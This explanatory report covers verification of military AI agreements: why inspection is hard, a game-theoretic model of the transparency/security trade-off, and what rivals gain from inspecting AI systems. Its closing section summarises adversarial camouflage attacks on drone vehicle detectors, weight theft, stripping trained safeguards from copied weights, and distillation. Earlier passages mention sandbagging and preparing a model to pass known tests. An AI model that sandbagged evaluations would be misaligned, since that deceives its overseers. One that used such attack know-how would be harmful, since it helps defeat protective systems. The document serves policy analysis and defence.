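# Transparency, verification and security risk in military AI cooperation

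## What verification means and why military AI is hard to inspect

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces build or use. It includes software that recognises targets in camera footage, weapons that steer themselves, and programs that advise commanders. Governments have discussed limits on some of these uses, but every proposed limit raises the practical question of how one state would find out whether another was complying. Most of the evidence is inside weapons and computers that armed forces keep secret. A rival allowed to inspect a weapon to check whether an agreement permits it may also learn how to defeat it.

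Two armed drones can have the same airframe, cameras, missiles and processors and differ only in their software. One fires only when a human operator sends a command. The other, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human action, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. If two states agree to allow the first and ban the second, an inspector who photographs and measures both drones will not be able to tell which one is banned. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon's sensors may be in plain view while the algorithm behind them is not.

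Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how arms inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside but carried different warhead arrangements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off, but no equivalent instrument exists for software.

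### Verification, confidence-building and monitoring

The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), written by a panel of government experts, gives the usual definition of verification as the collection and analysis of information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. The panel expected verification to detect and deter violations, and to let states that comply show that they do. An international agency may send inspectors, but the panel left ultimate responsibility for judging compliance with the states that joined the agreement.

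Engineers use "verification" differently from treaty inspectors. In the international vocabulary of measurement, JCGM's *2.44 verification* defines it as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". A manufacturer can verify in this sense that a drone's software recognises tanks as often as the contract specifies, without showing a foreign government who gives the order to fire. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study of how inspectors might check military systems for AI, warns readers not to confuse the two senses. An engineer also normally works with an owner who wants to find the faults, while a treaty inspector has to allow for an owner who is hiding them.

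A confidence-building measure is weaker than a verified limit. It is a usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes the short-term aim as correcting mistaken ideas about another state's motives, and notes that a government can take such a step alone or by agreement with others. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* lists instruments including the UN's register of conventional arms and its report on military spending. A state that publishes its policy on autonomous weapons takes this kind of step, which tells its neighbours more about what it says it will do but gives them no new way to check.

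Checking requires monitoring, which can be unilateral or cooperative. Unilateral monitoring means watching another state without its help, using satellites, intercepted signals or spies. Cooperative monitoring needs the watched state to take part, by admitting inspectors, declaring what it owns or accepting sensors on its equipment. The superpowers relied on unilateral monitoring for much of the Cold War, and it worked because missile silos and submarines are large. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes how the SALT agreements on strategic missiles added a promise not to interfere with the other side's surveillance or conceal prohibited activities from it.

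Computation is harder to watch from a distance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect unilateral methods to reveal the broad shape of a state's activity, such as its investment in chips and electricity supply, but little reliable information about what the computers are doing. A satellite might show how many drones are on a runway, but not which of them wait for a command. Agreements about the behaviour of military AI therefore depend heavily on cooperation. Cooperation also produces collateral information, which is whatever monitoring reveals beyond whether a state is complying. Fear of what a rival would do with that information can stop states from agreeing at all.

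### What there is to inspect

Mittelsteadt points out that a military drone is made up of subsystems, such as sensing, navigation, communications, targeting and firing, which an operating system coordinates. Some subsystems may use AI and others conventional programs, so one drone can contain several AI models or none. An inspector could also want to examine materials well beyond the aircraft.

| Part | What it is | What an inspector could learn |
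|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and other instruments that feed the system | What the system can perceive, but little about how it responds |
| Code | Instructions for tasks such as navigation and weapon release | Where a command to fire can come from |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves | How the model reacts to inputs of the inspector's choosing |
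| Training data | The images, signals or text from which the model learned | Which targets and conditions its makers prepared it for |
| Test records | Results of trials and simulations | Whether testing took place, and where the system failed |
| Chips | Processors that train the model or run it | Whether the hardware could support a given use of AI |

Only some of this is in the weapon itself. The training data, the test records and the chips used for training will usually be at a contractor or a ministry. An inspector with full access to the drone could still know very little about how its model was developed.

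Even civilian AI companies generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access, according to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*. Evaluators can question a model and read its answers, but cannot examine its weights, algorithms or training data. Armed forces have more reason to withhold access. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency towards other states. She finds governments far more willing to promise internal transparency, and considers a full audit by outsiders unlikely.

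### Why inspection is difficult

Mittelsteadt gives three reasons why people so often dismiss inspection of military systems as more trouble than it is worth: complexity, invisibility and secrecy.

The complexity comes partly from the length of the code and partly from machine learning. Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well, regardless of whether a person can read the result. An inspector who opened the file would see a very long list of numbers, with no label showing which ones would make the system fire without human approval. Marijan describes fitting a simpler surrogate model, such as a short decision tree, to the opaque model's outputs and studying that instead. A surrogate only approximates the original, however, so it is a poor basis for accusing a government of cheating. Mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts that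 people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that it cannot yet supply evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

Complexity may matter less for the two drones than this suggests. A fairly short piece of conventional code can determine whether a firing command has to come from a person. Mittelsteadt's own proposal to open only the "verification zones" around weapon release to inspection relies on that.

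Mittelsteadt uses "invisibility" to mean that a running algorithm leaves no outward mark. AI also has no fixed set of ingredients whose purchase would reveal a programme. The closest thing to a visible sign is a specialised AI chip, which he suggests inspectors could look for as a first check. A large drone that must react in real time probably needs such a chip. A small one may manage with an ordinary processor, so the absence of an AI chip is only weak evidence that a small drone doesn't use AI.

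Secrecy makes both problems worse. Competing states have reason to hide how their systems work, and even which systems use AI. Many experts have assumed that an inspector needs to see everything, since any uninspected part could contain a program that controls the trigger. If so, a state would have to reveal all the software in a front-line weapon to prove one fact about it. Marijan notes the fear that such openness would show an adversary how to corrupt the data or interfere with the system.

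A further obstacle, with no close parallel in missile inspection, is that the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre observe that this is far quicker and easier than building another missile or an enrichment plant, and they regard inspection as a weak option until this problem is solved. Mittelsteadt agrees that an inspection gives certainty only for a very short time. States could accept devices that monitor the software continuously and report any change, but armed forces also change software for legitimate reasons. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a routine improvement just before a conflict setting off an alarm, which other governments then interpret as a violation. States could also fix the permitted code in hardware, such as read-only memory, but the owner could then no longer easily repair it.

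The remaining obstacle to inspection is AI's civilian use. Lamberth and Scharre describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, that private industry leads and armies adopt. Fujimoto and Benz describe defence contractors partnering with AI companies to build military applications on their most advanced models, and Marijan points to off-the-shelf tools in use in Ukraine. A chip or a model is therefore not in itself evidence of a weapon, and an inspector tracing one to its source could end up inside a private company with trade secrets to protect.

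States have regulated uses of a general technology before, restricting submarines and aircraft without trying to ban the engines inside them. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a similar approach for AI, in which states restrict features that outsiders can observe. Instead of banning only autonomous small armed drones, states could ban all small armed drones, much as Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile and not only those with nuclear warheads. This would be easier to verify, but it would also take away human-commanded drones, which many armed forces want to keep.

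### Four things a state might have to prove

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the parties have promised. If they have agreed that a human will decide on each attack, the inspector has to trace the path from the operator to the weapon, including the communications link and the code that releases the missile, but may not need to examine the model weights. A drone that can wait for a command may also have a mode in which it attacks without one, so the inspector would also want evidence from use, such as protected records of past firings. People also disagree about what human control means. If it requires an operator who understands the system well enough to refuse its advice, the evidence has to cover training and working procedures as well as software.

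Verifying a promise that a system has passed certain tests requires different material: the test plan, the results, and some assurance that the version in service is the version that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the problem into evaluating the right model, protecting both parties' secrets during the evaluation, and ensuring that the evaluation measures what it should. The last remains difficult because the science of evaluating AI is young. Harack notes that an owner who knows the questions beforehand can prepare a model to pass them while defeating their purpose, so the inspecting side may need to keep its test secret too.

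It is harder to show that a weapon lacks a capability than to show that it has one. A single autonomous attack would prove that a drone can make one, but a hundred flights without an attack would leave the question open. Harack and colleagues treat this imbalance as a general difficulty of verification. They also list "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, among the open problems of model evaluation. Verifying a promise that a capability is absent therefore requires the widest access to the weapon, because an inspector who wants more than a sample of good behaviour has reason to examine the weights, the full code and any other place where the function could be.

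States might instead agree that no training run will exceed a set amount of compute, the specialised chips and processing time that AI needs. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors locate the chips, rule out facilities that could not support a large run, and check how the rest are used. The inspectors would work in data centres and might never see a weapon, so they would learn little about how AI is used in combat. A model from a small training run can still fly a drone that fires by itself. Testing a finished model does not replace access to data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that governments may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour, and that checks on publicly available systems would miss large unannounced deployments, such as those for cyber attack.

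Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort, because the devices are mobile and opening them to inspection is politically very difficult.

### How much certainty is enough

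No inspection system catches every violation, and arms controllers have long accepted a lower standard. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, explained that standard in a December 1987 speech defending the INF Treaty, a copy of which is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He considered verification effective if it showed, in time for a response, whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way." He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil.

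Nitze thought the treaty met his standard anyway, because a hidden missile is of little use by itself. The Soviet Union could not test such missiles, train crews on them or maintain their bases without being noticed. He added in his Senate testimony, reported in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, that a secret force would become steadily less reliable.

Mittelsteadt adopts the same standard for AI, but the reasoning behind it doesn't fit the two drones well. One drone with forbidden software is hardly significant, but the owner can copy the software to a significant number of drones at almost no cost, perhaps within hours. The software does not decay in storage, and the owner can test it in simulation while ordinary flights of the permitted drone keep the crews in practice and the airframes in order. Some of Nitze's argument still holds, since a commander may hesitate to trust autonomous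 targeting that has never flown in realistic conditions, and large trials are harder to hide. But Nitze could count on warning time because missiles were slow to build and maintain. The numbers of armed drones and data centres also change slowly, but the code that controls whether a drone waits for its operator can change quickly, so inspecting it once a year would leave the other side very little time to respond.

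## The trade-off between transparency and security as a bargaining problem

States often refuse the additional inspections that would give more warning than a yearly one, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could negotiate whatever political settlement an arms race would produce and save the money. Their failure to do so is usually explained by the fear that the other side will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state that is not arming can prove it by letting its rival look, and they set out to explain why it doesn't.

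### Two states, one of which may arm

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm, and state A may monitor B and respond. The two dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each of an unlimited number of periods. A begins each period by either offering B a share or taking a costly action that ends the game. The action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up by A. They treat these alike because each costs A something and protects its power relative to B.

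If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B can then pay for an attempt to arm. A successful attempt becomes obvious at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A failed attempt may go unnoticed, but openness makes A more likely to detect it. Openness can also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, because inspectors looking for a banned weapon may learn how to attack the base they are searching.

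Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or fights. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects.

In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A gives B a larger share in return. If A can watch B well enough with satellites and spies, B can remain closed. Otherwise the deal has to require B to be open, and it then has to meet two conditions. The table defines the symbols and gives their values in an invented example.

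| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | What a payoff next period is worth now | 0.9 |
| $1/(1-\delta)$ | Total value of the dispute over all periods | 10 |
| $k$ | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| $\lambda$ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| $\tau_c$, $\tau_o$ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is closed, and when B is open | 0, $t$ |
| $W_n^B$ | B's value from conflict once newly armed | 8 |
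| $W_c^A$, $W_c^B$ | Each side's value from conflict if B is unarmed and closed | 5, 4 |
| $W_o^A$, $W_o^B$ | Each side's value from conflict if B is unarmed and open | $5+st$, $4-st$ |
| $V_c^A$, $V_c^B$ | What each side gets without a deal | 5, 4 |
| $V_p^A$, $V_p^B$ | What each side gets if A catches B cheating and punishes it | $5+st$, $4-st$ |
| $S$ | Surplus from the deal: the total value minus $V_p^A$ and $V_p^B$ | 1 |

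A punishes B either by starting a conflict while B is still open or by returning to the situation without a deal, whichever gives A the higher payoff. $V_p^A$ is therefore the larger of $W_o^A$ and $V_c^A$, and $V_p^B$ is B's payoff from A's choice.

The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by cheating in secret:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

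The right-hand side is B's temptation, which is its expected gain from new arms minus the cost of trying to acquire them. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most the surplus $S$ as a reward for restraint. A can withdraw the reward if B's attempt succeeds, since success makes it visible, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

The security requirement concerns open breaches of the deal:

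$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

A could use what it has learned to start a conflict next period, which is worth $\delta W_o^A$ today. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly at a cost of $k$, and would get $W_n^B$ if it succeeded and $V_c^B$ if it did not. The 1 represents the current period, which the two sides have already divided. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by walking out, and the total available to divide is limited. The more A learns from its inspections, the larger the share it needs to be deterred from exploiting that information.

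### The example worked through

Suppose openness $t$ gives A a probability $t$ of detecting a failed attempt and shifts $st$ of conflict value from B to A. Here $s$ measures how severe the trade-off is.

With no deal, the two sides end up in conflict. If A tolerated B's arming, they would have about 9.64 to share after B's expected spending. But A can get 5 by fighting, and B can get about 4.79 by continuing to arm, which add up to more than 9.64. Conflict gives A 5 and B 4 and destroys the remaining 1. A deal without openness cannot prevent this, because A detects nothing on its own. B would risk losing 0.18 by cheating and expect to gain 0.62.

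With openness, the transparency requirement becomes $0.18+0.72t \ge 0.62+0.18st$, and the security requirement becomes $9.72+0.9st \le 10$.

| Severity $s$ | Least openness that deters B | Most openness that is safe for B | Openness at which a deal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | No limit | 0.61 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | No limit | 0.64 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | None |

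Suppose $s=0.4$ and A insists on openness of 0.9, which is more than enough to deter B. A could then get 5.36 from a conflict, and B could get about 4.69 by expelling the inspectors and arming. These add up to more than the 10 available, so no division keeps both in the deal. If A settles for openness of 0.7, its payoff from conflict falls to 5.28, and there is just enough for both. Once $s$ passes about 0.45, no level of openness allows a deal.

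The row for $s=0$ shows that fear of cheating does not by itself rule out a deal. B is as tempted to cheat as before, but inspection does it no harm, so it can accept as much inspection as A wants. Even if new arms would raise B's conflict value to 9.5 out of 10, a deal would still work with a detection chance of about 0.99. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the two sides would always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Their conclusion relies on an assumption about speed that fits missiles better than software.

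### What makes the trade-off severe

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what a deal limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants. Weapon-making is a small activity that a state could disguise as conventional explosives testing at any of many military bases, so inspectors would need to enter those bases. Severity also depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with the limited item. A country with a free press and civilian-run plants has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the plants and also protects the government from the population.

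*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) breaks the problem down into two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, A needs more access to detect a violation, and when integration is high, each visit reveals more about other equipment that shares the technology or stands next to it. Roughly, distinguishability affects how much openness a deal needs, and integration affects $s$.

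Vaynman and Volpe tested this on twenty-four weapons technologies. States have accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear plants, which are hard to tell from weapons plants, because inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. States have relied on intelligence for warships, which are common but easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in a "dead zone" because they are both hard to distinguish and widely integrated: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement on any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

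They expect military AI to end up in the dead zone too, but this is a forecast rather than a finding, since they excluded technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons. The forecast is also about AI as a whole, and particular military uses differ.

Drone autonomy has low distinguishability because banned and permitted drones differ only in their software. Integration is also high, so inspectors searching a factory for banned drones would see how many permitted ones it could make in a war, and perhaps the trade secrets in their power systems. How much they would learn about the drone itself depends on which parts they have to examine. If engineers can separate the code that passes on a firing command from the code that recognises targets, as Mittelsteadt hopes, inspectors could examine the firing-command code without learning how to fool the targeting. The value of $s$ would be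 much lower for that code than for the whole drone.

Decision-support software, which recommends targets or plans to commanders, looks worse on both counts. It can run on ordinary computers and needs no distinctive vehicle. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes contractors' tools that assign tasks to drones and propose "kill-chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Among these contractors, Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An inspector may therefore find a model closely related to a commercial one, connected to intelligence reports and the positions of the state's own forces. Those inputs make the tool useful, and few armies would show them to a rival to get an agreement about software.

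Large computing clusters are easier to find than to inspect. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checked the size of a training run could learn how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley fears a feedback loop in which states restrict access because they worry about spying, and the resulting doubt leads to demands for more access.

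States can make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and markets. These markers would help an honest state show which of its systems are military, but a dishonest state could leave them off, so inspectors would still have to look for unmarked systems. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. That requires much less access, but the other side can respond only after harm has occurred.

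### Better monitoring can be better spying

New monitoring tools make cheating easier to detect, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that some of them make agreement less likely. A tool that collects more evidence of compliance may also collect more information unrelated to compliance.

Small satellites improve unilateral monitoring. They photograph more of a country more often, and they do so whether or not there is a treaty, so using their pictures for verification adds no security risk for the watched state.

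Another factor is "demonstrable control", the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove to the other side that the limit holds. Vaynman compares a human inspector with a fixed camera. The host can choose the inspector's route but cannot stop her from turning her head or find out what she remembers. With a camera, the two sides can agree on the resolution and the field of view. A surveillance drone invited in to check an agreement offers little demonstrable control, because it can change course, and proving that it won't might require revealing how it works.

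The remaining factor is concealment. Technology makes agreements harder to reach when it hides violations, but easier when it hides unrelated secrets. Vaynman notes that most innovations will probably hide both.

Vaynman concludes that using AI to analyse what monitors collect makes agreements that rely on unilateral monitoring easier but cooperative ones harder. A state once had a fair idea of what it needed to hide. If its rival can use AI to combine scraps of information from many sources, the state can no longer tell which scraps are dangerous to reveal. The rival can't easily reassure it, because showing how the analysis works would give away the rival's own secrets. Daley adds that the monitored state has to consider what future systems might extract from data collected today. This worry is more reasonable now than when Vaynman wrote in 2021, because AI has improved enormously since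 then. Vaynman suggests that rivals build the monitoring tool together from the start, so that both know its limits.

In the example, a better tool raises $t$, which helps, but it may also raise $s$. If it raised $s$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the deal would fail at any detection rate.

### How far to trust the model

The assumption about speed matters most for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short enough that B can make only modest progress before A reacts. This is clearly true of battleships, but it may not be true of software that an owner can copy to a whole fleet within hours. If the chance of success in one period in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.5, B stands to gain 1.7 by cheating and to lose at most 0.9, even when inspection is harmless ($s$ is zero) and detection is certain, so there is no deal. Under these conditions, a deal is possible only if the chance of success is no higher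 than about 0.28. Fear of cheating alone can therefore prevent an agreement if the forbidden change takes less time than the response to it.

The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of the most advanced AI between a leading country and a follower. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower started cheating, the faster it could catch up. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Cooperation can no longer be sustained after 18.9 months, when the time to respond falls below about 6.9 months. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat those as negligible and count only the damage to security.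 A real agreement would involve both, so Gan's estimate of 18.9 months is probably optimistic in this respect.

Three other simplifications matter less or are easier to correct. Coe and Vaynman rule out false alarms. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, although a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain because B may be punished despite complying. Routine updates to military software could make the rate high.

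They also let only one side arm, but their appendix extends the model to two states that both arm and monitor, with similar results. A deal is possible as long as the trade-off is not too severe for either state. This is discouraging for rivals with different secrets, because the more vulnerable one can block an agreement that would suit the other.

Finally, apart from B's decision to arm, both sides know everything in the model, including how much a given inspection would help A in a war. Real governments have to guess how much it would help. In Coe and Vaynman's account, American officials before 2003 took Iraq's fear of exposure as evidence of hidden weapons. Guessing is harder with AI, since a state may not know what an adversary could do after seeing its model weights. A cautious government would assume the worst and act as if $s$ were higher than it is.

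### Rival explanations

Coe and Vaynman argue that the domestic opposition many scholars blame for the rarity of arms control is a symptom of the danger that inspection poses to security. Hawks in a legislature may demand inspections so intrusive that the other side refuses them, or that their own armed forces refuse to accept the same in return. If inspection were harmless, each side could grant whatever inspections the other's hawks wanted, which would end the dispute.

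The reply works only if some level of access would satisfy the hawks. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgement which opponents of a treaty can keep revising. Scientific evidence limits the plausible standards but doesn't determine which one is adequate. An opponent who objects to any agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and with AI there will be many to choose from. Domestic politics is then an obstacle to agreement in its own right, though a severe trade-off between transparency and security makes the opponents' case easier to argue.

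The other main rival explanation is that states seek an advantage and refuse limits because they expect to win the race. The American think tank NIPP (2026), for example, argues in issue 665 of its Information Series that China is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and so gains if everyone else slows down. Coe and Vaynman's response to this explanation is that even a state that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so the two sides could write the expected lead into an agreement and save the cost of the race.

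This argument is persuasive if both sides expect the same result. If Washington expects to stay ahead and Beijing expects to overtake it, no agreement can give each what it expects to win, even if inspection is harmless. The model excludes this disagreement by assuming that both know the payoffs. Vaynman and Volpe observe that states have used flexible provisions in past agreements to handle uncertainty about future technology. Such provisions may help with gradual change, but they help less if a government believes, as Daley allows it might, that a sufficient lead in AI would be permanent.

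Beliefs about the prize can also favour agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is pessimistic about arms control for AI in general, but argues that states could control the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without fully resolving the trade-off. A smaller prize could make that possible. In the example, even with $s$ at 1, lowering B's value from being armed from 8 to 6 opens a narrow range for a deal, with $t$ between about 0.64 and 0.71. A state that feared losing control of what it built would have reason to value the prize less.

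The historical evidence supports the trade-off as a common obstacle to agreement but does not show how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman examine the arms races involving Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, which they note account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains.

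### Three ways to ease the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that should make agreements easier, one of which is a third party that inspects everything but reports only whether the inspected state is complying. In the model this lowers $s$, in principle to zero, provided that both sides trust the inspector to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out. A mistake would do more damage with AI, because someone who copies a model's weights has the complete system and can study it at leisure.

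Better sensors can improve unilateral monitoring enough that a deal no longer requires openness. In the example, A would have to detect about 61% of failed attempts on its own. Satellites may achieve roughly that rate for the construction of large data centres, but could hardly do so for drone software.

Open societies are easier to watch from outside, so two open rivals should reach agreement more easily than two closed ones. When only one rival is open, it needs inspection more than the closed one does, and the closed one has more to lose from it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position for most of the Cold War, and the United States and China are in a similar one now.

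## What an attacker gains from seeing inside an AI system

The bargaining model represents the harm from inspection as one number, $s$. For a military AI system, that number depends on what the inspector sees. A rival can use what it learns to copy the system or to find situations where it fails. Experiments on image and radar recognition measure the danger of a rival finding such failures fairly well. Most of the evidence on copying comes from studies of how AI companies protect their models.

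### Attacks with and without inside knowledge

Slightly altering a picture, or changing how an object looks to a camera, can make a recognition model miss a vehicle or misidentify it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Most of their experiments are civilian, but Fujimoto and Benz expect military systems to share the weaknesses of other AI.

How an attacker finds the right alteration depends on its access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, so it can calculate how each small change would shift the model's answer, make the most damaging change, and repeat. An attacker that can only submit pictures and read the answers has to search by trial and error, which may take thousands of queries. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) deals with an attacker that cannot query its target. Such an attacker prepares its attack on a substitute model that it can see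 inside, hoping that the attack will "transfer", meaning that it will also fool the target.

A state that wants to attack the AI model in an enemy drone normally has to design its attacks using substitute models. An inspection would let it query the real model if its inspectors were allowed to run tests. If they could also copy the weights, the state could carry out white-box attacks, which are designed using the model's internal workings.

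*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared these kinds of access on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The attacker could change each colour value in a picture by at most 4 steps out of 255. Against an ordinary model, the best outside attacks succeeded about 90% of the time, so hiding its weights would have achieved little. Inside knowledge mattered much more against models with adversarial training, meaning that their training had included adversarial examples. The table gives success rates against three such models.

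| Defended model | Attacker has the weights | Best attack using queries | Best attack using only a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (small) | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 (medium) | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| Swin-L (large) | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |

The last column understates the danger because the substitutes in those runs were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues used defended substitutes against Swin-L, the success rate of an attack that made no queries rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and that of an attack that combined substitutes with queries rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Having the weights still doubled the attacker's best success rate.

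Keeping a model secret gave much less protection in an experiment closer to military use. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested three models that detect vehicles in paired visible-light and infrared pictures from drones. They tuned an attack with full knowledge of one detector, then tried it on all three. The attack hid vehicles 64% to 91% of the time from the detector used for tuning, and 59% to 91% of the time from the other two. Tuning the attack on the target detector itself, rather than on another, raised its success rate by 0.3 to 10.4 percentage points.

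This may be partly because all three detectors were trained on the same images, which a rival would not normally have. Adversarial training also helped less than on ImageNet. Attacks developed on a different detector still succeeded 52% of the time against a model with this defence, down from 78% without it. But Zhu and colleagues altered stored images, not real vehicles, and some of the alterations might be hard to reproduce on a battlefield.

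Results for radar are mixed. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated changes to the scene around military vehicles in radar pictures taken from the air. An attack designed with full knowledge of the recognition model fooled it on 69.1% of the pictures it had previously got right, compared with 7.4% for random changes of the same kind. The attack fooled one model it was not designed for even more often (76.9%), but attacks prepared on other models were weaker when transferred. These results all come from simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues know of no validated demonstration against a radar in flight.

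Attacks in other 2026 experiments varied widely in how well they transferred to unfamiliar models. The camouflage in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) cut the precision of unfamiliar vehicle detectors by at least 47.1%. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), precision fell by about 0.37 on average across detectors, but by only 0.18 for the most robust one. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attempt to make a driving system misjudge another vehicle's position, but the best transferred attack moved the apparent position by only 0.13 metres. Hiding a vehicle from an unfamiliar model seems much easier than controlling what the model gets wrong.

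*Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transferred attacks come with no guarantee of success. An army with the enemy model's weights can test its camouflage on the actual model before risking a convoy, instead of finding out in combat whether it works.

### Weights and source code

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes what a thief gains from stealing a model's weights as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run and adapt the model without doing its own research. A leaked test report only shows where the system fails, and the owner can respond by retraining the model or not using it in those conditions. The owner cannot take back copied weights, and the thief can run unlimited tests on them and eventually find the failures too.

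*AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are part of a model's weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the safeguards. If a drone waited for human approval only because its makers had trained the model to do so, someone with a copy of the model could train the copy not to wait.

The loss is largest for the general-purpose models that contractors build into command software. The most powerful models cost billions of dollars to train, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. A small recognition model built for one country's cameras is worth less to a rival with different cameras, although the rival could still use it to practise attacks.

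The risk an inspection adds depends on how secure the model's weights already are. RAND grades the security of weights on a five-level scale. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study behind the scale identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights. ProtoThema reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below, able to withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but an intelligence service that succeeded would have no reason to announce it. If a rival can already steal a model, admitting its inspectors adds less risk than it appears to. This applies mainly to commercial models, since armed forces presumably guard their classified networks better.

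A rival can also copy part of a model's capability without obtaining the model file. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from leading American models. The method is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Inspectors who could question a military model without limit might do the same. A cap on the number of questions would make distillation and trial-and-error attacks harder, but would also limit how thoroughly the inspectors could test the model.

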